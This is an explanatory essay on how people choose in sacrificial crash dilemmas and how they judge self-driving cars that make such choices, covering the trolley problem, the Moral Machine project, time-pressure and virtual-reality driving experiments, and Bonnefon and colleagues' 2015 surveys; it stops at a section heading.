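# How people make life-and-death choices and how they judge machines that make them

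## The argument for studying both human choices and human judgments of machines

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should act when their actions have moral weight, and how to build machines that act that way. Self-driving cars have become one of its main examples because, in some crashes, the car may be able to save one person only by hitting another. Researchers study both what people do when they face this choice themselves, often with only seconds to act, and what people think when a machine faces it.

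The philosopher Nyholm (2018) describes a typical case in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. A car carrying five passengers suddenly detects a heavy obstacle and cannot stop in time. If it stays on course, all five die. If it swerves onto the pavement, they live but the car kills a pedestrian. This is a sacrificial dilemma, a choice in which every option harms someone, typically killing one person or letting several die. The utilitarian choice does the least total harm, which here means swerving. The deontological choice respects a rule or right, such as not killing, even if more people die, which here means staying on course. Nyholm then reverses the numbers, with one passenger in the car and five pedestrians on the pavement. Both choices are now to stay on course, because swerving would kill more people and also break the rule against killing. The passenger, who may also have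 bought the car, may still prefer that it swerve.

Both cases descend from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson named in 1976. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the man, although each kills one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the "problem" is this difference. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) explains that philosophers want to know why killing a smaller number to save a larger one seems permissible by some methods and not by others. A doctor, for instance, may not cut up a healthy patient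 to save five who need organs. Psychologists later used the cases in experiments, counting how many people pick each option under different conditions.

### The argument as the Moral Machine's makers put it

In 2016 a group at the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Iyad Rahwan led the group, according to Knight Science Journalism. Ars Electronica, an Austrian media-art organisation, credits the concept to Rahwan, Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff, and the development to Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Paiju Chang.

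On 11 August 2016, Boing Boing's *Website asks you to think like a self-driving car and decide who* reproduced the site's short statement of why such a project was necessary. According to the statement, machines are supporting or taking over increasingly complex human activities, from cars on public roads to rockets that land themselves on self-sailing ships. With greater autonomy, they can end up making choices "involving human life and limb". The statement concludes that people need a better understanding of how humans make such choices, and also "a clearer understanding of how humans perceive machine intelligence making such choices", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Who dies?*.

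That is a compressed argument. Spelled out, it has roughly these steps:

1. Engineers are giving machines tasks in which people's lives are at stake, and are leaving machines to do more of this work unsupervised.
2. In some of the situations that follow, every option open to the machine harms someone or puts someone at risk.
3. Which option the machine takes is then a moral question as well as a technical one.
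4. Knowing how humans make such choices helps to answer that question.
5. Knowing how humans judge a machine that makes them helps too.
6. So the people who build and govern these machines need both kinds of knowledge.

It is hard to dispute that dividing up harm is a moral matter, and *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) treats this as common ground. The argument needs support for its two claims about what knowledge helps (4 and 5), but the statement offers none.

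The website covers only people's views of machines. MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page describes its users as outside observers who judge, for example, whether the death of two passengers or of five pedestrians is more acceptable. No user takes the role of a driver. What a car should do is also a different question from how people would react once it had acted.

Researchers in machine ethics were late to take an interest in public perception. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the field's name in 1987, and its researchers first met at a symposium in 2005. They mainly wanted to build machines that could act ethically. In 2007 Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reported that, within a narrow domain, a program could extract an ethical principle from examples of ethical judgments and then act on it. In *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), Wendell Wallach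 and Colin Allen were already wondering whether driverless trains would run into trolley cases. The large surveys of public opinion on crashes involving self-driving cars started in 2015. *Moral machines*, Awad's MIT thesis, is about how people perceive machines' moral judgments.

In the same early period, the philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Implicit agents were machines with safety built into them, such as a fail-safe, while explicit agents could reason about a situation and act on an ethical decision. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, use "implicit" more broadly. Their implicit moral machine is any machine whose mistakes can do harm, such as a diagnostic program that gets a diagnosis wrong, and their explicit moral machine is one that has to resolve moral dilemmas. A self-driving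 car is both, since it can fail to see a pedestrian and could, at least in principle, have to choose which of two pedestrians to hit.

### Whether such crashes happen

The industry usually replies that the dilemmas will not arise. Trent Victor, who led Volvo's technical work on crash avoidance, told IBTimes UK that driverless cars would keep "within a zone where conflicts are resolvable". Nyholm describes two philosophical versions of this doubt. Rebecca Davnall argues that when somebody is inside the stopping distance of a car with working brakes, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid the crash will also have too little time to make a meaningful choice. Most Moral Machine scenarios stipulate sudden brake failure, so Davnall's argument does not apply to them, but requiring brake failure also makes them rarer.

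Bonnefon and his co-authors answered in 2015 that even improbable events will occur once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them in any case. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) adds that nobody can estimate well how often such dilemmas occur, because drivers who died cannot report whether they faced one and survivors may not have noticed. It concludes that society has to agree beforehand on how to handle these cases, however rare they are.

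This seems only half right. Rarity does not remove the need for a rule, but it does affect how much thought the rule deserves, and "brake in a straight line" is a reasonable candidate. Awad and colleagues have a stronger point that does not depend on cases like brake failure. In the far more common situations where harm is possible but not inevitable, a car still divides risk among the people around it. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches divides risk by how much room it leaves the cyclist.

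### A choice made in advance

Members of the Moral Machine project write in CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research organisation, that drivers have so far reacted in accidents by reflex and impulse. With a self-driving car, people hand over a decision that they never reason through themselves. A doctor or a judge usually has time to reject a machine's recommendation, but nobody has that time in a crash. Nyholm notes that typical human reactions are too slow for the car to return control to the driver.

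So somebody has to settle the car's behaviour beforehand. Frances Kamm imagined this situation in 1996, with a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it would run into pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. They are not weighing a particular patient against a particular pedestrian, because they do not know who either will be. They are picking a policy, and they have months to think about it. A driver who swerves badly can plead panic. The people who wrote the ambulance's software cannot. (If engineers train the driving software on examples instead of writing its rules, perhaps no one considered the case at all, but they still had time to test for it.)

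A policy also applies to many crashes. In a case from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A human driver might aim for the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and that choice would affect only one crash. If every car in a fleet did the same, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets. Philosophers disagree about whether all cars must follow the same policy. Jason Millar thinks owners should choose their own settings, since the car acts as their proxy, while Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone is safer if all cars use the same ones. Patrick Lin calls individual choice a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose on racist grounds. But even owners who choose their own settings do so before the crash.

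This makes the value of studying human choices less obvious than the website's statement suggests. Experiments that give drivers in virtual reality only seconds to decide put them under time pressure that programmers don't face. Such research can still serve as a baseline. Several policy reports propose that self-driving cars should at least be safer than the average human driver, and people are poor judges of that average. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a representative sample of American drivers in which the median respondent claimed to be in the top quarter and believed that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. Researchers therefore need to measure what drivers do rather than ask them. Having cars copy human choices is harder to justify, because it assumes that what people do in haste reflects values they would stand by afterwards.

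### Why it might matter what people think of the machine

At least three different reasons could support the study of perception, and they need different evidence.

The Moral Machine's makers base their argument mostly on public acceptance. If people reject a machine's choices, they may refuse to use it or use it badly, and its benefits would be lost. Awad and colleagues write that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work "would be useless" if citizens disagreed and opted out. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on the Moral Machine survey mentions that people may feel uncomfortable about life-and-death decisions made without human oversight. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* raises the same concern about medicine, the law and the military.

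In 2015 Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, with 393 participants, the median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government left its crash rules alone and 21 if the government made it minimise casualties. The researchers inferred that such a regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology. That inference holds only if the cars are safer, stated intentions predict purchases, and crash rules matter to buyers alongside price and convenience. The survey probably exaggerates how much crash rules matter, because participants pictured their own death just before answering the question about buying. The researchers also warn that they measured public sentiment when the issue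 was very new.

One real episode suggests that the public does react. At the 2016 Paris motor show, a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. Surveys suggest buyers want this, but there was an outcry and he retracted the statement. Still, public acceptance is a practical matter, separate from whether a crash rule is right. A manufacturer could win acceptance with a good advertising campaign without changing the rule.

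A second reason is that people exposed to a risk may have a claim to a say in it. Pedestrians do not buy the car or agree to its terms, but it can kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues, writing about machines whose mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, hold that it is ethical to consider the preferences of the people at risk. They add that one should ask whether non-experts know enough to have an informed opinion. To support this reason, a study would have to reach the people who bear the risk, inform them, and combine their answers fairly. A survey of volunteers on a website falls well short of that. Giving people a say also does not oblige policymakers to follow public opinion, as Awad and colleagues accept. The philosopher John Harris objects that rules about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoon-like pictures,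 but someone can agree with him entirely and still believe that pedestrians deserve a say.

The most ambitious reason is that common moral judgment may be evidence of what is right. The project's members state in CNRS News that their purpose is not to determine what is moral. Nyholm examines the idea and is sceptical. Most people have hardly any experience of self-driving cars, so their attitudes will probably change. Surveys record which option people prefer without asking them to justify it. People also want everyone else's car to minimise harm but their own car to protect them, and no plausible principle would justify both. Popular judgment would count as evidence only if it were informed and fairly stable on reflection, and if someone supplied a philosophical premise about why judgments of that kind tend to be correct.

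It is useful to keep these reasons separate because the same result can support one and weaken another. For example, people praise the self-sacrificing car but decline to buy it. That finding is crucial to anyone worried about public acceptance, but it casts doubt on treating people's judgments as evidence about morality.

### Where the trolley comparison breaks down

Most of this research uses trolley-like cases. In 2016 Nyholm and Jilles Smids gave three reasons to doubt that the literature on such cases can guide the design of real cars, which Nyholm restates in his 2018 article. One is that trolley cases allow only a handful of considerations to count, whereas designers have to deal with all the complexity of actual traffic. Another is that trolley cases set moral and legal responsibility aside. When a student asks whether pushing the man off the bridge would mean prison, the teacher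 usually says to ignore that. After a real crash, responsibility is among the first questions people ask. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and Tesla accepted none when a man died that year in a car running on Autopilot, a system that the driver must supervise.

Their remaining objection is that the bystander at the switch knows that either five people will die or one will, while someone programming a car doesn't know which situations it will meet or what each manoeuvre will lead to. The programmer has to work with probabilities and with harms of unknown size. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen have since added that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, but in traffic one party may have caused the danger by behaving recklessly. It can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

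Geoff Keeling defends comparing trolley cases with real crashes. He argues that trolley cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, which no real gas obeys exactly, and that they don't have to be likely because their purpose is to clarify people's priorities. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find Foot's and Thomson's early papers more directly useful, because they offer ways to distinguish people already involved in an impending crash from those who are not. Nyholm himself has since come to think the comparison is worth making, if only because listing the differences shows what matters about real crashes.

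Keeling's defence works better for questions about priorities, such as whether a passenger's life should count for more than a pedestrian's, than for questions about amounts. A programmer who knows that someone would sacrifice one person to save five for certain still needs to know what they would do if swerving gave the five a 60% chance of surviving.

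## Drivers with seconds to decide in virtual reality

People can take their time over a trolley case, but a driver about to hit somebody has only a second or two to decide. If haste changes what people choose, drivers may act differently in a crash from how they would say they'd act if they had time to think, and anyone who wants to learn from human choices has to decide which of the two to study. Psychologists have a theory that predicts such a change, and they have tested it by hurrying some people and slowing others down.

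### What two theories predict about haste

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) summarises Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which two mental systems compete when someone faces a sacrificial dilemma. One is intuitive and emotional, and favours the deontological choice because it reacts with aversion to breaking a rule. The other is controlled and reasons about the results, so it favours the utilitarian choice. This would explain why most people pull the switch but refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Pushing takes personal force and uses the man's death as the means of saving the others, so the aversion is strong and reasoning rarely overcomes it. Greene and his colleagues also found that people took longer to give utilitarian answers to emotional dilemmas while doing a mentally demanding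 second task, which suggests that those answers require effort.

Fiery Cushman objects that both systems must involve feeling and thought. He distinguishes them instead by how they assign value to actions, using two mechanisms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. One mechanism attaches a value directly to an action. People have learned from experience that shoving others is bad, so shoving feels bad whatever the outcome. The other mechanism predicts an action's outcome and gives the action the value of that outcome. People have no such bad experience with pulling a lever, so the first mechanism doesn't weigh against pulling one to save more lives.

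Greene's and Cushman's theories both treat refusing to push the man as the quick response, so they predict fewer utilitarian choices from people in a hurry, at least when the act itself is repellent. On Greene's account, a more vivid, emotional presentation should make people more likely to follow the rule, whereas on Cushman's, showing people the consequences can draw their attention to the outcome and make them more utilitarian. Neither theory makes a very definite prediction about steering a car, which drivers do all day without harming anyone.

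In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) tested the prediction about haste. Some participants had to answer within 8 seconds, and others had to think for 3 minutes first. In high-conflict dilemmas like the footbridge, the hurried participants gave fewer utilitarian answers. In a second experiment with no time limit, they told one group to answer intuitively and the other to deliberate. The intuitive group answered much faster and was again less utilitarian.

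Later results fit Greene's theory less well. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) ran a far larger experiment, with 543 people under time pressure and 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas and the delayed group to 45.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. A separate experiment with a distracting mental task found no general effect either. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave the standard trolley dilemma to 119 female students in Japan. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% when the students answered intuitively to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion, whereas Greene's theory predicts a rise. Participants' feelings don't always fit the theory either. Those in *Pulling the lever in a hurry* reported more unpleasantness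 and arousal in trolley-like dilemmas, which the theory predicts should be the calmer kind.

These results may conflict partly because the studies used different dilemmas. Suter and Hertwig found their effect where the act was repellent, while Hashimoto and colleagues used the switch dilemma. But all of these time limits are long compared with the time a driver has in a crash, since 8 seconds is enough to read the question twice.

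### One second to choose a lane

Sütfeld's group came closer to real driving by putting 105 people, most of them students or visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Their headsets showed a two-lane suburban road. Two obstacles came out of fog, one in each lane, and the participant used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. The car had no brake. By changing its speed and the distance of the fog, the researchers gave participants either 4 seconds or 1 second to choose, while a rising tone marked the time left. The controls stopped working about 15 metres before the obstacles, and the picture froze and faded to black just before impact. Everyone made nine choices under each time limit.

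Trials with an empty lane let the researchers count mistakes, because it is safe to assume that people who hit the only obstacle on the road did not mean to. Drivers hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had 4 seconds and in 12.0% when they had 1 second. Each participant typically had one such trial at each speed, or about 100 trials per condition, so these percentages represent only roughly three and twelve mistakes.

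To describe the remaining choices, the researchers fitted a *value-of-life model*. It gives each obstacle a single number, and it predicts a choice from the difference between the two numbers on the road. If obstacle A has the value *a* and obstacle B has the value *b*, then, leaving aside small corrections for the lanes,

P(driver spares A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability is 50% when the two values are equal, and it climbs towards 100% as A's value rises further above the other. When drivers had 4 seconds to choose, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference is 0.64, and 1/(1 + e^−0.64) is about 0.655, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy in about 65.5% of his encounters with the man.

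The values come from each obstacle's encounters with all the others, so the model can predict drivers' choices even between two obstacles that rarely met. There were 153 possible pairings and 909 trials at each speed, or about six trials per pairing. The predictions can differ from what drivers did. The woman's value was 1.79, slightly below the man's, which implies that drivers would sacrifice the man about 42% of the time when the two met. They actually sacrificed him in four out of five encounters, but five are too few to support a conclusion about men and women.

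The model predicted about 92% of the choices made in 4 seconds and about 81% of those made in 1 second, on trials that the researchers had not used to fit it. A single scale seems to be enough to predict these choices, because the model did slightly better than a much larger one that had a separate parameter for every pairing and could represent circular preferences, such as goat over boar, boar over deer and deer over goat.

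However, a simpler model with one value for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) did almost as well, scoring 91.2% and 80.5%. The researchers preferred it because it needed far fewer parameters, and they rejected their own hypothesis that distinctions within a category would matter. So these data give no good reason to assign the boy and the man different values, and the 65.5% is best taken as an illustration of the arithmetic. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because many trials set a person against an animal or an object, and even a simple model can predict those choices.

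When people had only 1 second to decide, the values shrank to about half their previous range. People in a hurry may care less about the difference between a person and a goat, but random mistakes could also shrink the values. The values measure how consistently people choose, and someone who sometimes presses the wrong key looks less consistent about everything. If the mistakes with an empty lane came from guessing, which is wrong half the time, then a 12% error rate means that about a quarter of the hurried choices were guesses. By a rough calculation, guessing at that rate would cut the model's accuracy from 92% to about 84%, which would explain most of the drop to the 81% that the researchers observed. Sütfeld and colleagues say they cannot tell whether hurried moral decisions are less clear-cut or whether mistakes explain the whole change.

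Participants were slightly reluctant to leave their starting lane when they had 4 seconds to decide, but this *omission bias* disappeared when they had only 1 second. This fits neither Greene's account nor Cushman's. If staying in lane counts as obeying the rule against killing, extra time made people more deontological.

The group later questioned that interpretation in *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), noting that someone who is actively driving may not see staying in lane as doing nothing. One of the paper's two studies repeated the time-pressure test with 93 people and only human obstacles, comparing limits of 1.2 or 1.6 seconds with limits of about 4 seconds. Across the paper's conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. Age was the strongest influence, although it had added nothing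 useful to the 2017 model, probably because the earlier experiment had too few trials of one person against another to detect its effect. Severe time pressure weakened the preference for the young. The researchers again could not tell whether participants had cut short their moral evaluation or had simply misjudged a figure's age or hit the wrong key.

### Hurried answers and people on foot

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked 807 Americans, recruited online, whether a self-driving car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. Participants saw drawings adapted from the Moral Machine, and a countdown gave half of them 5 seconds to decide and the other half 30. Of those given 5 seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30.

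Both figures exclude 198 people, or 24.6% of the sample. The survey software accepted answers after the countdown had ended, so the researchers dropped people in the hurried group who took longer than 7 seconds. They also dropped people in the unhurried group who took less than 7 seconds.

This could well bias the result. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but removing slow deciders from the hurried group and fast ones from the unhurried group undoes that. If people who decide fast by temperament also tend to spare the pedestrian, a gap would appear even if the countdown had no effect. In two of Frank and colleagues' later online studies, where nobody faced a 5-second or 30-second condition, people who took longer to answer were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian, which suggests that fast deciders do tend to spare the pedestrian. The gap of 15 percentage points is therefore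 probably larger than the countdown's true effect.

Their last study is a better test because the software enforced the time limit and repeated any missed dilemma later, so the researchers did not have to exclude anyone. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each made 84 decisions with a limit of either 5 or 60 seconds. Participants who took an observer's point of view sacrificed the pedestrians in 38.8% of decisions when hurried and 49.6% when not. Haste multiplied the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian by 0.44 in the first online study and by 0.71 in the laboratory, where 1 would mean no effect. The effect therefore remains without the exclusions, but it is smaller. The laboratory study also used different people and more varied dilemmas, which may explain some of the drop.

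Frank and colleagues interpret the effect as a shift towards deontology. The first study cannot show this, because with one life on each side there was no utilitarian option. Their third study can, because it put a second passenger in the car, so that killing the pedestrian saved a life overall. Hurried people still chose it less often. Among observers, 26.4% of the hurried sacrificed the pedestrian, against 42.2% of the unhurried. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, the figures were 4.3% and 60.0%. The study used the same exclusion rule and divided 286 people among six groups, which weakens what looks like strong support for dual-process theory. It is also odd that most of the unhurried "pedestrians" chose to die, when only half of the unhurried "passengers" sacrificed the pedestrian to save themselves.

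Two newer experiments make the deontological reading harder to defend. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, surveyed 406 people and gave about half of them at most 15 seconds per dilemma. Swerving spared the pedestrians and put the passengers at risk. People chose to swerve in about 64% of answers with the limit and 61% without, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The limit also added little time pressure, since people in a pretest had taken 15.5 seconds on average. Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the difference to an instinct to swerve away from an object on the road. Frank and colleagues had already tested for a similar effect by reversing the dilemma, so that the car would kill its passenger if it stayed on course. People still favoured the pedestrian about as often, even though sparing the pedestrian now meant not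 swerving.

In the other experiment, reported in *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026) asked 185 people to imagine being the passenger of a self-driving car that could sacrifice either them or three people crossing the road. One group had 7 seconds to answer, another had to wait 60 seconds, and a control group had no time limit. In the first of three dilemmas, 68% of the hurried group chose to sacrifice themselves, compared with 52% of the delayed group and 60% of the control group. None of these differences was statistically reliable. The researchers had no funding and planned for a sample that gave them a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the hurried group was the most utilitarian of the three, although dual-process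 theory predicts that it would be the least.

All of these results fit a simpler description, that people in a hurry spare whoever is on foot. Doing so led to more deaths in Frank and colleagues' study with two passengers, and fewer in Dalla Bona and colleagues' dilemmas. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including one in which participants on a virtual mountain road had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's. Those with 5 seconds sacrificed themselves more often. Frank and colleagues note that Americans learn as children that drivers must not harm pedestrians, and Cushman's action-based mechanism would quickly produce a response learned that early. This account is a guess made after seeing the results. Two of the four results behind it are weak, and none of the experiments was designed to test it.

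### Failing to see and failing to steer

Most people in those last experiments only had to pick an answer on a screen. A driver also has to notice who is on the road and turn the wheel in time. These demands mattered a lot in a driving-simulator study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, in which 32 drivers had 2 seconds to respond in poor visibility. When they could hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% made the utilitarian choice of hitting the one. Even when the other path was empty, only 62.5% steered away from the five.

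Nobody thinks it better to kill five people than none, so the remaining 37.5% of drivers must have missed the free path or failed to take it. Because so many failed even with an empty path beside them, the 43% figure is not evidence that drivers opposed saving the larger number. Without the empty-path scenario, the researchers might have concluded that most drivers put rules above lives. The gap of about 20 points between the two scenarios could reflect some reluctance to steer into the single pedestrian, but if the researchers split the drivers evenly, it amounts to about three people.

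The eye-tracking data support the same conclusion. *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) found that drivers short of time were less likely to glance at the left and right sides of the crosswalk. A driver who has not looked at both sides is not choosing between hitting one person and hitting five.

Steering habits can also be mistaken for moral preferences if the single pedestrian is always on the same side. The 31 students in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a later simulator study, made more utilitarian choices when they had more time, but they also preferred steering right to steering left.

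The number of seconds alone is a poor measure of how rushed a decision is. In a 2014 experiment that Sütfeld's group cites, participants in the cockpit of a virtual trolley had 2.5 seconds to choose a track and saved the group in 96% of trials. A half-second difference can hardly explain the gap between 96% and 43%. The trolley participants knew that a choice was coming, made it repeatedly, and had a clear view of the tracks. In the online study *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could intervene when pedestrians appeared 1, 2 or 3 seconds before impact. They also generally avoided the group of five.

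Researchers could deal with much of this by including trials with an empty path at every time limit and using the failure rate there as a baseline. Sütfeld's group and Samuel's both included such trials, which are the most informative part of either experiment. People with 1 second and a key to press failed 12% of the time in Sütfeld's experiment, while people with 2 seconds failed three times as often in Samuel's.

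### Whether virtual reality measures action

Researchers turned to virtual reality to see what people do in a dilemma, because a written one records only what they say. Pucci and Gagliardi report a 2016 experiment on the footbridge dilemma in which 10% of the people who read it said they would push the man, while 70% of those who stood on the virtual bridge with a joystick pushed him. A second, larger study by the same team found 10% and 63%.

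The team used Cushman's theory to explain the result, arguing that people who can see the five on the track attend to the outcome. Greene's theory explains the result less well, because the virtual bridge also raised people's heart rates, and emotion should have made them more likely to follow the rule. But when other researchers made the consequences of standing by even more striking, participants' choices did not change. The gap between choices in virtual reality and on paper also varies in size. In one later comparison, 43% pushed in virtual reality and 31% said on paper that they would.

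The gap almost disappears in traffic dilemmas. In the other study of their 2019 paper, Sütfeld and colleagues compared a realistic 3D road with a plain description in words, and a headset with an ordinary monitor. The 85 participants made much the same choices in every version. The clearest exception came from the study on haste, where participants valued elderly people more in the realistic version. This may only be because the virtual pensioners looked too young, as some participants said they needed longer to tell them from other adults.

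Participants using the headset had about 4 seconds to decide, while those using the monitor had no limit, so opposite effects of the headset and the time limit could have cancelled out. That seems unlikely, because people with unlimited time gave 72% to 82% of their answers within 4 seconds. Playing a lot of video games also made no difference, which slightly eases the concern that participants treat the road as a game. The researchers suggest that the footbridge dilemma sets a moral rule against the number of lives saved, whereas most traffic dilemmas involve choosing which victim to spare, and people may already have a view on that.

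If they are right, the expensive equipment adds little to studies of whom drivers choose to spare. Researchers still need it to study whether drivers see and react in time, which no questionnaire can measure.

Pressing a key while wearing a headset is also very different from killing someone. The team behind the first virtual trolley problem, quoted by Pucci and Gagliardi, called the method only an "important intermediate step", because real acts have legal, social and emotional consequences that virtual ones lack. This difference matters most for self-sacrifice. In one of the reviewed studies, about 70% of participants gave up their virtual lives to save five to seven pedestrians, but they were in no real danger.

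In a 2018 study that came closer to a real choice, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant gave the shock to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as those who faced it, and a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what that person did. Shocking a mouse is much less serious than running someone over, but as with the virtual footbridge, people acted in a more utilitarian way than they say they would.

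### From hurried drivers to algorithms

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude from their 2017 results that people are badly equipped to make moral decisions quickly, and that an algorithm's decisions can be "largely preferable" under high time pressure. Their participants were inconsistent even with a full second to decide, which is more than drivers usually get in such emergencies, and even though they knew that a choice was coming.

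The experiment is not enough to support this inference, because the researchers compared hurried people with less hurried people and did not test an algorithm. A consistent program can also be wrong, as it would be if it always hit the boy. Drivers' inconsistency under haste is a reason to prefer the machine only if their slower choices are better, and if the machine would make those better choices and see the road well enough to carry them out. Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt that a car could always recognise the relevant features of the people around it in time.

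The argument is much stronger where everyone agrees on the right answer. Whatever one thinks about trolley cases, a car that detects an empty lane and moves into it is better than a driver who misses it. The clearest failures in these experiments were of that kind. They support letting cars do the seeing and steering, but they don't settle whom a car should hit when no lane is empty.

In the same paper, the researchers also argue that a car's decisions should follow human decisions "made in the same context", because moral judgment depends so heavily on context. This is hard to reconcile with their case for algorithms. If haste is part of the context, the car should copy people's hurried choices, including their mistakes. If it should copy their slower choices instead, the reason must be that those choices are better, and that claim needs justification.

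Frank and colleagues' results make it even harder to say which human choices a car should copy. In their laboratory study, people who were not rushed sacrificed the pedestrians in 43% of decisions when they imagined being a pedestrian and in 58% when they imagined being a passenger. Time pressure lowered both figures, so a programmer who wants to copy human choices has at least four sets of results to choose from. Tolmeijer and colleagues let people answer "no preference", and people did so 18.9% of the time. A survey that allows only two answers would make these people appear to have a preference, and a car that copied their answers would be acting on preferences they didn't have. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest asking which behaviour people find unacceptable, because they think agreement about the best behaviour is out of reach.

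Sütfeld and colleagues recommend value-of-life models partly because a car will face unequal risks, such as near-certain death for a dog against a 5% risk of injuring a person. But multiplying each value by its probability is not a sound way to compare such risks, because the values measure how reliably people choose one outcome over another, not how much worse one outcome is. Nearly everyone would rather lose one pound than two, so a model of this kind would place the two losses far apart, although they differ by only a pound. To learn how people weigh risks, researchers have to include risks in the choices they present. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments that did so, in which participants decided whether their self-driving car should swerve into a wall or carry on towards five pedestrians. Participants were more willing to swerve when the danger to the driver was low or the danger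 to the pedestrians was high, and more willing still when they believed that other drivers had chosen to swerve.

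## What people want a self-driving car to do in the Moral Machine survey

### A car that people praise and do not buy

Driving experiments record what people do at the wheel, while surveys can ask what rule a car should be given before any crash happens. Bonnefon and colleagues asked this in six surveys between June and November 2015, and published the results in *Science* in 2016. They paid 25 cents each to American participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

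Most participants approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger for a larger group. In the first survey, 76% preferred the death of one passenger to that of ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how manufacturers ought to program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and their median answer was 85. But in the second survey, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

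The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member beside them. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when a relative was on board, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. However, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it had to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians.

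In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms, once for how moral each one was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying it.

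Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which everyone is better off if all cooperate, but each person does better still by leaving the cooperating to others. Suppose a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. Your chance of dying is 1 in 11 if every car minimises deaths and 10 in 11 if every car protects its passenger, so you should want all cars to minimise deaths. But you can choose only your own car, and it affects your survival only when you are inside it, where the protective model always saves you. You are therefore safer with that model whatever other people buy. If everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a 10 in 11 chance of dying in such a crash.

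The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, such as one requiring vaccinations before children start school, but participants did not want one. In the fifth survey, 376 people rated whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, and their average agreement was only about 40 out of 100, even for an algorithm that would save ten lives. The sixth survey found similar reluctance, and participants said they were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government set its crash rules.

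Nobody in these surveys was actually buying a car, so the size of the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy is uncertain. The gap was in the same direction even when the surveys asked about it in quite different ways.

### What a visitor to the Moral Machine saw

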